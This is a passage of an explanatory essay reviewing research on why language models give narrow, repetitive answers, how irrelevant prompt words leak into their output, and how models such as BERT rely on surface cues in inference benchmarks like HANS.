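This has the same form as the temperature formula, with γ in place of 1/T. If γ is 2 and all eight endings for "Terraforge" are equally good, "Online" again goes from 30 to 56 per cent. But this change is in the model's own probabilities, so it remains when the user sets the temperature to 1. When one answer is better, r_true also affects the probabilities. Typicality matters most when the answers are equally good, and many possible names for a game are nearly so.

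To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score but could differ in overall helpfulness. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. This is decent evidence of a preference for typical text, though equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable. The estimates are based on average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in a formula for whole answers.

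Typicality bias can't account for all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues followed the open model Tulu 3 through post-training and scored the diversity of the poems it wrote. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after training on example answers, and to 10.8 per cent after the preference training that followed. More than half of the fall therefore happened before any preference ratings were used. The Mistral model in Jang and colleagues' comparison also narrowed, although its developers describe its post-training as using only example answers.

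Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, point to the choice of training examples instead. They compared two versions of the open model Olmo 3 that had the same kinds of training but on different data. After training on example answers, the version whose examples came from just two other models had lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity of meaning. The version with examples from more sources had lost 38 per cent, even though it started from the first version's narrowed weights. Preference training then removed another 4 points from the first and 23 from the second, leaving them about equally narrow. Typicality bias could still reduce diversity during preference training, but a chatbot could also learn to overuse "Online" from a narrow set of example answers, whatever the raters like.

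### Sameness in separate conversations

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known measurement of how similar chatbots' answers are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real users 50 times, at a temperature of 1. They compared the answers by measuring the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8, while random pairs from the whole collection fell between 0.1 and 0.2. At a temperature of 2, with very unlikely tokens filtered out, 61 per cent of pairs were still above 0.8.

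Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, since answers to different requests don't share a topic. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity thus comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. There was also no comparison with people answering the same requests, so we don't know how much more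 alike the models' answers are than human writers' would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the main example from the original study by Jiang and colleagues, a request for a metaphor about time. The original study described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river, and the other comparisons were spread over many images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Much of that variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85 per cent used a river. Sharpening would produce this pattern of one dominant answer and many rarer ones if the base model already favoured rivers.

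Character names are closer to the sandbox example. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four recent models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. The name Elias appeared in 26.5 per cent of the 20,000 stories, Mara in 16.7 per cent and Elara in 13.1 per cent. Just over half the stories had a lighthouse, and 88.3 per cent contained at least one of the same 11 words. Each request was separate, so the models couldn't have copied names from earlier stories.

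These names are a problem for the simplest version of the typicality account, because they are not typical. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels and about as rarely in web text. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found a similar mismatch in stories written by 20 models and model variants in four languages. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most popular in official name registers. In French, only Leo was on both lists, accounting for 16.6 per cent of generated characters and 0.7 per cent of births.

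The typicality account could still be right, because its formula depends on how likely the base model is to use a name in a story written on request, which a count of words in novels doesn't measure. But Hamilton and Mimno found a more direct possible cause in the post-training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose data they could search. Of its 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 per cent in the example answers, 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the final stage, which used rewards. They think a small number of stories may have had a disproportionate influence. If so, a chatbot could put "Online" in every name even if the word isn't especially common near "sandbox" on the web.

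The nearest evidence on product names comes from software. Models that write code sometimes refer to packages that don't exist, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares the names that different models make up. On average, two models shared 22 per cent of their combined names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of 1,005, which could come from overlapping training data or similar naming habits.

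### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If post-training has narrowed a model's answers to a request for one thing, a different kind of request may produce more varied answers. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for the names of US states this way, the probabilities it stated were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. Direct requests for one state mostly produced the same few, such as California and Texas.

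In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary requests. When writing poems, Tulu 3 kept about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity after preference training with this method, and 24 per cent when asked directly. But the stated probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. In the joke ratings too, asking for a list raised the score from 1.83 to 2.93, while adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01.

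Mozo Quesada and colleagues adapted the method to character names. The model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. At first, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time. The new procedure cut this by 89 per cent on average, and by 95 per cent when a program also counted the names and rejected those already used often.

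Banning the 20 most frequent names worked less well. Repetition fell overall, but other names became common instead, such as Hemlock in stories by Gemma, a Google model. The share of English characters with real first names also fell, from 52 to 20 per cent. Jang and colleagues saw the same kind of shift when they asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when they told it not to, it answered 37 in 52 per cent. A user who banned "Online" might likewise get ten names ending in "Realms".

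More variety would not fix the underlying association either. If Verbalized Sampling worked perfectly in the invented example, "Online" would appear in about three of the ten names instead of all ten. But the right rate for a user who has asked for an offline game is 2 per cent, and whether the model reaches it depends on which words in the prompt affect its choice.

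## Do irrelevant words in a prompt steer what a model writes?

Irrelevant words in a prompt can steer what a model writes, at least in prompts that researchers wrote to look for the effect. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it answered "school bus driver". Liking yellow is hardly evidence about someone's job, but American school buses are yellow. The researchers call it semantic leakage when an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the meaning of what a model writes.

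In their other examples, GPT-4o named "eucalyptus leaves" as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas, and "Stayin' Alive" as the favourite song of a doctor. A word can also affect the output through a meaning it doesn't have in the prompt. After a sentence in which a woman gives a man the green light for a project, GPT-3.5 had him send out invitations in a bright green envelope.

"Sandbox" can lead to the same error, since sandbox games have nothing to do with sand. In an invented example, a model asked to name a sandbox game set in space suggests Dunekeep, which leaks the word's literal meaning. Names ending in "Online" are a less clear case, because "sandbox" is relevant to the request and only its association with online play is irrelevant. A clearer case would be a user who mentions that her brother plays *EVE Online*, asks for names for her own offline game, and gets names ending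 in "Online".

### The Leak-Rate

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts for models to complete. Each prompt includes a concept, such as a colour, an animal or an occupation, that is irrelevant to the completion. They paired each prompt with a control that omits the concept. For example, the control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" is "His favorite food is". They ran both versions on three GPT models and ten Llama models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and normally collected ten completions each time.

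They then measured whether the completion of the test prompt was more similar to the concept than the completion of the control was:

score = 1 if sim(concept, test) > sim(concept, control)

score = 0.5 if the two are equal

score = 0 if sim(concept, test) < sim(concept, control)

If the test completion were "eucalyptus leaves" and the control completion were "pizza", the score would be 1, because "eucalyptus leaves" is closer in meaning to "koalas". The Leak-Rate is the average score, as a percentage. If the concept had no effect, the test completion would be closer about half the time, so chance is a Leak-Rate of 50 per cent.

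The researchers measured similarity in three ways. GPT-4o's Leak-Rate was 76.9 per cent with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token; 70.4 per cent with SentenceBERT, which compares embeddings of whole texts; and 85.0 per cent with OpenAI's embeddings. All 13 models scored well above chance on all three measures. The lowest figure was 61.2 per cent, for GPT-4 with SentenceBERT.

Among the Llama models, the versions with post-training leaked more than the base models. The table gives the BERTScore figures.

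| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The difference for Llama 2 13B was too small to be statistically significant, but the post-trained version also scored higher in all five pairs on the other two measures. Gonen and colleagues suspect that post-training rewards answers that are less generic and seem to contain more information, though they didn't test this. The higher scores are compatible with post-training making answers less varied, because a model can give almost the same answer every time to one prompt and still change that answer when a single word of the prompt changes.

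Llama models leaked most at a temperature of 0, and usually leaked less as the temperature rose. That makes sense if the irrelevant word gives one answer a slight advantage, which a low temperature then enlarges. The GPT models showed no clear trend, but OpenAI's service gave varying answers even at a temperature of 0, so it is unclear whether the setting worked as expected.

Leakage also occurred in Chinese and Hebrew, and in prompts that began in one of these languages and ended in English. It occurred in stories and recipes as well as in short blanks. GPT-4o set a story about a child named Coral in a coastal town called Seaview, with crabs and dolphins, and gave a user with a blue pan a recipe for blueberry pancakes.

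### What a rate of 85 per cent means

A Leak-Rate of 85 per cent doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the answers are wrong. The score records only which completion is closer to the concept, so a similarity of 0.31 against 0.30 counts as much as 0.90 against 0.10. Chance alone also produces a rate of 50 per cent. Suppose, to simplify, that the concept always moves the answer towards itself in a share s of the prompts and has no effect in the rest. Then

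Leak-Rate = s + (1 − s)/2

and a rate of 85 per cent corresponds to an s of 70 per cent. By the same formula, GPT-4o's SentenceBERT figure of 70.4 per cent corresponds to an s of about 41 per cent. Both figures describe the same completions, so a lot depends on how one measures similarity. In any case, a man who likes yellow can perfectly well drive a school bus. The researchers also chose concepts with strong associations, so the rates can't tell us how often leakage occurs in ordinary requests.

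Human judges also found a lot of leakage, though less than the automatic measures did. Two English speakers who didn't know the study's purpose judged which completion was more closely related to the concept. For the post-trained Llama 3 70B, their answers gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7 per cent, against 71.2 to 77.3 per cent for the automatic measures. The two judges agreed with each other fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39).

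The metric counts some output that isn't leakage. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, describes a model that continued "The house was painted green. She saw a" with "green house". The model was referring back to the house, but the repeated "green" counts as leakage. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, also object that comparing a single word with a whole sentence is ill-defined, because the two may not have comparable embeddings. These problems matter most for small differences between models and less for the basic finding, which the human judges confirmed.

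### The coherence objection

One might reply that the models are doing what a sensible reader would do. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, discuss an example from Hobbs: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Readers look for a connection between the two sentences, and may wonder whether there is a spinach shortage in France. Someone who has to finish "He likes yellow. He works as a" may likewise assume that yellow is mentioned for a reason, and "school bus driver" gives the first sentence a point that "accountant" would not.

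Smilga also suggests that leakage may help keep a text coherent. The smallest model in that study, with half a billion parameters, continued "She saw a" with "tree in the yard" whatever colour the house was in the previous sentence. A larger model gave a different continuation for each colour. The smaller model scored better on the leakage metric, but only because it largely ignored the previous sentence.

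Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger connection than one would expect in natural text. However, they compared the models' answers with the same models' answers to the controls, not with what people would write. So the Leak-Rate shows that the concept affects the answer, but not that the effect is larger than one would expect in natural text.

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested one version of the objection, that the model's output reflects a consistent picture of a person. Someone who likes koalas, for example, might be the kind of person who would try eucalyptus. To test this, some prompts linked the concept to one person and then asked for a completion about another, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Each of the 246 concepts appeared in three forms, which used a pronoun for one person, one person's name twice, or two different names.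 The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the base and post-trained versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Leakage stayed well above chance in all nine models when the names didn't match, and in four of them it was higher than when the names matched. So leakage can occur without the model building a profile of one person, although profile-building might still add to it in some models.

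A more general expectation of coherence could still explain the result. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish texts that are coherent because they stay with the same person from those that are coherent because they stay with the same topic. Chen and colleagues removed the connection through a person but not the one through a topic. A reader who sees Henry's koalas and then a question about Michael's food may still expect the koalas to matter, because otherwise there was no reason to mention them. A better test would state in the prompt that the two sentences came from different documents.

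### Walking past a cosmetics store

Chen and colleagues then tested whether stereotypes could leak in the same way. They collected 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store, and asked the nine models for a person's likely gender. In the direct version, the person was involved with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect version, the concept was only part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). Its control was "Someone was walking down the street".

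With the indirect version, female-associated concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent. On average across all the concepts, the indirect version shifted answers towards the stereotype 73 per cent as much as the direct version did.

A small shift might be justified, because in one of the indirect sentences the person sees an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers often choose their audience by gender. But walking past a store is surely much weaker evidence than shopping there, so it should change a model's output much less.

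The question itself may have encouraged guessing, because it asked for the *likely* gender and the store was the only clue. A second test avoids this. The researchers gave four base models only the first sentence and compared the probabilities of female and male words, such as "She" and "He", as the next token:

shift = log[P(female)/P(male)] after the concept − log[P(female)/P(male)] after the control

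A positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype, because the sign is reversed for male-associated concepts. The average shift was 0.81 for direct sentences and 0.66 for indirect ones, or 81 per cent as large. If the logarithms are natural, a shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped gender. Indirect sentences with neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop, also moved the models slightly towards female words, so the controls weren't perfect. This mostly cancels out in the average, because it raises the figure for female-associated concepts and lowers it for male-associated ones.

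Coherence could also contribute. A writer who mentions a cosmetics store in a story's first sentence may be more likely to be introducing a woman. If so, the models have learned something about how writers choose details rather than about who walks past shops.

### Words with no connection at all

Coherence is a much less plausible explanation when the irrelevant text is a single random word. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put various texts before simple factual questions. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of the inside of a mango made "Promotion" more probable as the answer. The researchers use the term "contextual entrainment" for a model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. They found it in GPT-2 XL and in all four Llama models they tested.

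The irrelevant tokens typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the earlier text could multiply these by 10 to 100. The absolute increase was often still small. A token that started at 1 in 100,000 would reach only 1 in 1,000 after a hundredfold increase, so it would still rarely appear. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the meaning of the text mattered too. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers selected 3 to 10 per cent of the attention heads and set their output to zero.

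*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to whole sentences. Including "Paris is part of France" in a prompt made that sentence a more probable answer to a question about which country Tokyo is in.

This shows that prompt words can affect the output even when they have no plausible connection to it. But contextual entrainment concerns repeated words, and "school bus driver" doesn't repeat "yellow". The two effects may or may not share a cause. Entrainment would matter for the game names if the user had typed "Online" in the request, perhaps even to say that the title shouldn't include it.

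Responding to earlier text is often useful too. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When Niu and colleagues first told it that the primary language of Russia is Russian, its top answers included "Spanish".

### Secret words in stories

The yellow and koala prompts include no instruction to ignore the first sentence, but in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, explicitly told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories with different secret words and had to choose the one that belonged to a given word. Guessing would be right half the time.

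No story contained its secret word, but five of the seven models matched words to stories more often than chance. In a second version, the researchers told the writer to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret word. Each figure in the table comes from roughly 370 to 420 comparisons.

| Model | Correct when the instruction was not to hint | Correct when it was to avoid all associations |
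|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Figures well below 50 per cent are also evidence of an effect. If the secret word had not affected the stories, the reader would have been right about half the time. Instead, the writers produced stories so unlike the word that the reader tended to pick the other one. When the word was "patience" and the instruction was to avoid all associations, Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. Only DeepSeek's result in the last column is indistinguishable from chance.

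*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a shift in the opposite direction. Models told to avoid a concept rarely named it, but their text was still closer to it in meaning than text from prompts that didn't mention it. The wording of the instruction may explain the difference, since most of Holtzman and West's models also shifted towards the secret in their writing when the instruction was milder.

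With "violin" as the secret word, Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. With "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The lighthouse story is weaker evidence because Hamilton and Mimno found that models often write about lighthouses anyway. The overall result doesn't depend on well-chosen words, since Llama 4, DeepSeek and the two Claude models still scored between 60 and 70 per cent with 15 nouns picked at random.

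The instruction not to hint reduced leakage in most models. When the prompt said only "Your word is" followed by the word, four of the five models in this comparison scored between 97 and 100 per cent. This is hardly a fault, since a writer could reasonably take the word as a topic. Adding the instruction lowered the scores of Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet by 20 to 27 percentage points, but Opus scored 78 per cent with or without it.

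An expectation of coherence doesn't easily explain these results, because the prompt told the models not to make the connection. Holtzman and West think the instruction may partly defeat itself, since a model has to take account of a word to avoid it. In support, they report that when they told models to focus on a second word instead, Llama 4's stories revealed the real secret no more often than chance (51 per cent), but revealed the second word 71 per cent of the time. All the readers in these tests were models, so we don't know how much a human reader would notice.

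Unlike stories, short jokes showed leakage at or close to chance for every model. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Game names are also short, and a chatbot that ended every name with "Online" regardless of the prompt would show no leakage either. The absence of leakage therefore doesn't show that a model is responding to the relevant words.

### Size and newer models

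It is unclear whether larger models leak more. Smilga tested four post-trained Qwen2.5 models on the original 109 prompts and on 720 new ones about colours.

| Parameters | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69.3% | 77.5% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2% | 79.4% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
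| 3 billion | 83.0% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 80.6% | 73.4% | 66.4% |

The smallest model has the lowest rate in three of the four columns, but the 3-billion-parameter model, rather than the largest, has the highest in three. Smilga attributes most of that model's high rates to repeating words from the prompt, such as giving a cake with "tangerine orange" icing "tangerine orange" candles. The two studies used different versions of SentenceBERT, so the SentenceBERT figures don't support Smilga's conclusion that Qwen models leak more than the GPT and Llama models in the original study.

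Holtzman and West found a clearer increase with size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters left no detectable trace of the secret word, while one with 70 billion reached 84 per cent. Gemma 3 rose from 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 83 or 84 per cent at 12 and 27 billion. A small model may lose track of the secret word over a long story, so this may not be the same trend as in sentences with a few missing words.

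Köprü and colleagues found that a related effect, which they call expression leakage, was weaker in larger Llama models. They put an emotional but irrelevant sentence before the text to be completed and measured whether the tone of the completion changed. After "She received an angry phone call", a small Llama model continued "The painting reveals" with "a dark secret about her husband's past". However, tone and subject matter could respond differently to model size.

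None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The newest models in the secret-word experiment were Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the mismatched-names experiment included only one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 responded so differently to the same instruction that neither model's results can reliably predict how a newer model would respond.

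## Which surface cues have models used in place of meaning?

Semantic leakage affects free text, where it is hard to call any single completion wrong. Classification tasks have right answers, so researchers can test models on cases where a surface cue points to one answer and the meaning to another. In such tests, models have relied on single words and on words that two sentences share. There is weaker evidence that they also rely on a sentence's grammatical pattern.

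### Answering from half the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and labels the second as necessarily true given the first (entailment), necessarily false (contradiction), or neither (neutral). The second sentence alone is not enough to choose the right label. For example, "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is running" but follows from "The man is taking a nap".

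In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone, using only their words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, a large public dataset, it was right 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which has more varied text, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, against about 35 per cent.

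The classifier could do this because of how people wrote the sentences. Crowd workers received a first sentence and wrote three more, one for each answer. They often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, an entailment by replacing a specific word with a general one, and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a reason. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. In their example, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset.

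To find such words, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each answer:

PMI(word, answer) = log [ p(word, answer) / (p(word) × p(answer)) ]

"Nobody", "no" and "never" appeared in contradictions much more often than chance would predict. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the first sentences described pictures of dogs. Each of the five strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI appeared in at most 3.2 per cent of the contradictions, so the classifier's score must have come from many weak cues.

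The classifier's success shows that the data contained cues, but not that more capable models used them. To find out whether they did, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into "Easy" ones, which their classifier had got right, and "Hard" ones, which it had got wrong. In the Hard examples, the cues in the second sentence are missing or misleading. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4 per cent on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7 per cent on the Hard part.

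That is a large gap, but 72.7 per cent is still more than twice what guessing among three answers would give, so the model must also have used the first sentence. Some Easy examples may also be easy for a good reason. "Animal" is a cue for entailment, but a dog really is an animal. For the same reason, the researchers doubted that deleting the Easy examples would solve the problem. If all the contradictions containing "no" were deleted, the word would remain mostly in entailments and neutral sentences and become a cue for those instead.

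The same words still work as cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a classifier that sees only the second sentence. A training method meant to reduce reliance on such cues changed the full model's accuracy on SNLI's ordinary test by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy on an ordinary test is a poor measure of whether a model relies on the cues, because the test examples contain them too.

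### Choosing an argument by its "not"

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned to fill in missing words, and researchers usually trained it further on a particular task. Niven and Kao (2019) examined its surprising success on a test of reasoning in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose which of two further statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

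In the best of 20 training runs, BERT chose correctly 77 per cent of the time, only three points below untrained people. That score seemed too high, because answering an item like this requires some knowledge of monopolies and search engines, and BERT had seen only 1,210 training examples.

The researchers looked for words that appeared in only one of the two warrants, and measured how often that warrant was right. "Not" was the strongest cue. It appeared in only one warrant in 64 per cent of the items in the whole dataset, and that warrant was right in 61 per cent of those. Always choosing the warrant with "not", and guessing on the other items, would score about 57 per cent. On the test items alone, the warrant with "not" was right only 52 per cent of the time, and the same rule would barely beat chance, so "not" can't explain BERT's score by itself. The researchers also found weaker cues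 in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and in pairs such as "will not".

Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the warrants and no argument to complete. BERT still reached 71 per cent in its best run. Adding back only the reasons raised this to 75 per cent, and adding back only the claims raised it to 73. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to account for the six points between 71 per cent and BERT's best score with the full argument. The sum is not very convincing, because it compares only the best runs. In the median run, BERT did worse with either addition than with the warrants alone.

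Their other test is much more persuasive. For every item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, so that the wrong warrant became the right one. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the warrant has to be that all other search engines redirect to Google. A rule based only on the warrants will pick the same one both times and be right only once, so the cues in the warrants no longer predict the answer.

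On these mirrored items, BERT averaged 50 per cent and never exceeded 53. Niven and Kao concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes what BERT learned from those 1,210 examples. The result is weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned, because its training data rewarded a shortcut that didn't work on the mirrored test.

### Taking shared words for entailment

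A cue can also lie in the relation between two sentences. A second sentence that reuses words from the first often follows from it, so a model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words match. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three versions of this rule. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84 per cent, and then gave it HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs they generated from templates. Each rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs that test it.

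| Rule: the second sentence follows if... | A case where it fails | Training examples for / against | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
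| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

Each count of training examples includes the counts below it. The counterexamples may not have helped much. Of the 261 counterexamples in the top row, 133 have a negation in the first sentence that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the one about shared words.

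BERT's scores in the last column are far below chance. A model that answered inconsistently would have been right about half the time or more, so a score of 4 per cent means BERT was consistently applying something like the rule. It gave the wrong answer every time the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three other models, with different designs, did about as badly.

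People also find some of these sentences hard. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" thought that Jerry had played the violin. The 95 online participants who judged the HANS pairs also made mistakes, but unlike BERT they didn't favour one answer. They scored 75 per cent when the correct answer was entailment and 77 per cent when it wasn't.

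McCoy and colleagues think BERT had the necessary grammar but that its training examples probably did too little to teach it to use it. Other tests had shown that the same version could match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. To check their explanation, they added 30,000 sentence pairs of the same types as those in HANS, about 8 per cent of the size of MultiNLI, and trained BERT again. It then scored 100 per cent on all three kinds of trap.

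BERT might just have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some types of sentence left out. BERT still correctly judged every pair with a swapped subject and object when the added data contained no such pairs, so it had learned something more general than the templates. But in one run, the added data included pairs with a passive first sentence where the second sentence didn't follow, and none where it did. BERT had previously been right every time about pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but after this training it was wrong every time. It had probably replaced the rule about shared words with a rule that passives never entail anything.

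### How later models do

GPT-4 avoided most of these traps, at least compared with BERT. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests that includes the HANS pairs, and used it to test chatbots from several companies. The table gives accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, on the three kinds of HANS pair where the rule fails, and on MultiNLI pairs with an added negation. Each model's second row gives its accuracy when the prompt told it to reason step by step before answering.

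| Model and prompt | Ordinary pairs | Shared words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3% | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 53.1% |
| Gemini-Pro, step by step | 72.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5% | 96.8% | 39.9% | 11.1% | 59.7% |
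| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 79.0% | 99.1% | 58.2% | 71.6% | 62.1% |

Some of the improvement from BERT to the newer chatbots may come from how the models were prepared for the task rather than from better understanding. BERT had just been trained intensively on MultiNLI, with all its cues, whereas the chatbots received only a description of the task.

Reasoning step by step usually helped, but it lowered GPT-4's score on cases where the second sentence was an unbroken stretch of the first. The written reasoning can also contain the shortcut. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that this was syntactically identical to "The professor recommended the bankers", and wrongly concluded that the second sentence followed from the first.

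For the negation test, the researchers added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of the second sentence. Since green is obviously not red, the right answer should stay the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell by 31 points. It also answered "contradiction" more often, as one would expect if it had linked negation with contradiction. But odd extra text seems to be a problem in itself, since GPT-4 scored 71.2 per cent when the researchers added harmless phrases without a negation, such as "and true is true", in the same place. Two of the six negated phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change" (sic), are also debatable, and a careful reader might deny that a sentence containing either of them follows from anything. But that would affect only about one pair in nine, too few to explain the whole fall.

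Examples in the prompt can worsen these errors. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples from MultiNLI, its accuracy on the grammatical-unit traps fell from 40.2 to 9.3 per cent, while its accuracy on the matching pairs where the rule is right rose from 67.5 to 96.7 per cent. It now answered "entailment" to most pairs of both kinds. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews many such studies and distinguishes the preferences a model already has from the shortcuts it picks up from examples in the prompt. These shortcuts needn't depend on particular words. If the examples happen to pair sentences about cities with negative labels, a model may give a negative label to a sentence about a city that isn't in the examples. It must then have recognised that the new word names a city, so it is using a concept, but one unrelated to the task.

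Song and colleagues also report that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts, but the HANS results only partly support this. Scores from only the cases where a rule fails can be misleading, because a model that always answered "entailment" would score zero on them and 100 per cent on the half where the rule holds. Over both halves, the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters did better than the one with 8 billion on shared words (96 against 87 per cent), about the same on unbroken stretches (70 against 68), and worse on grammatical units (48 against 60).

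### Sentence patterns

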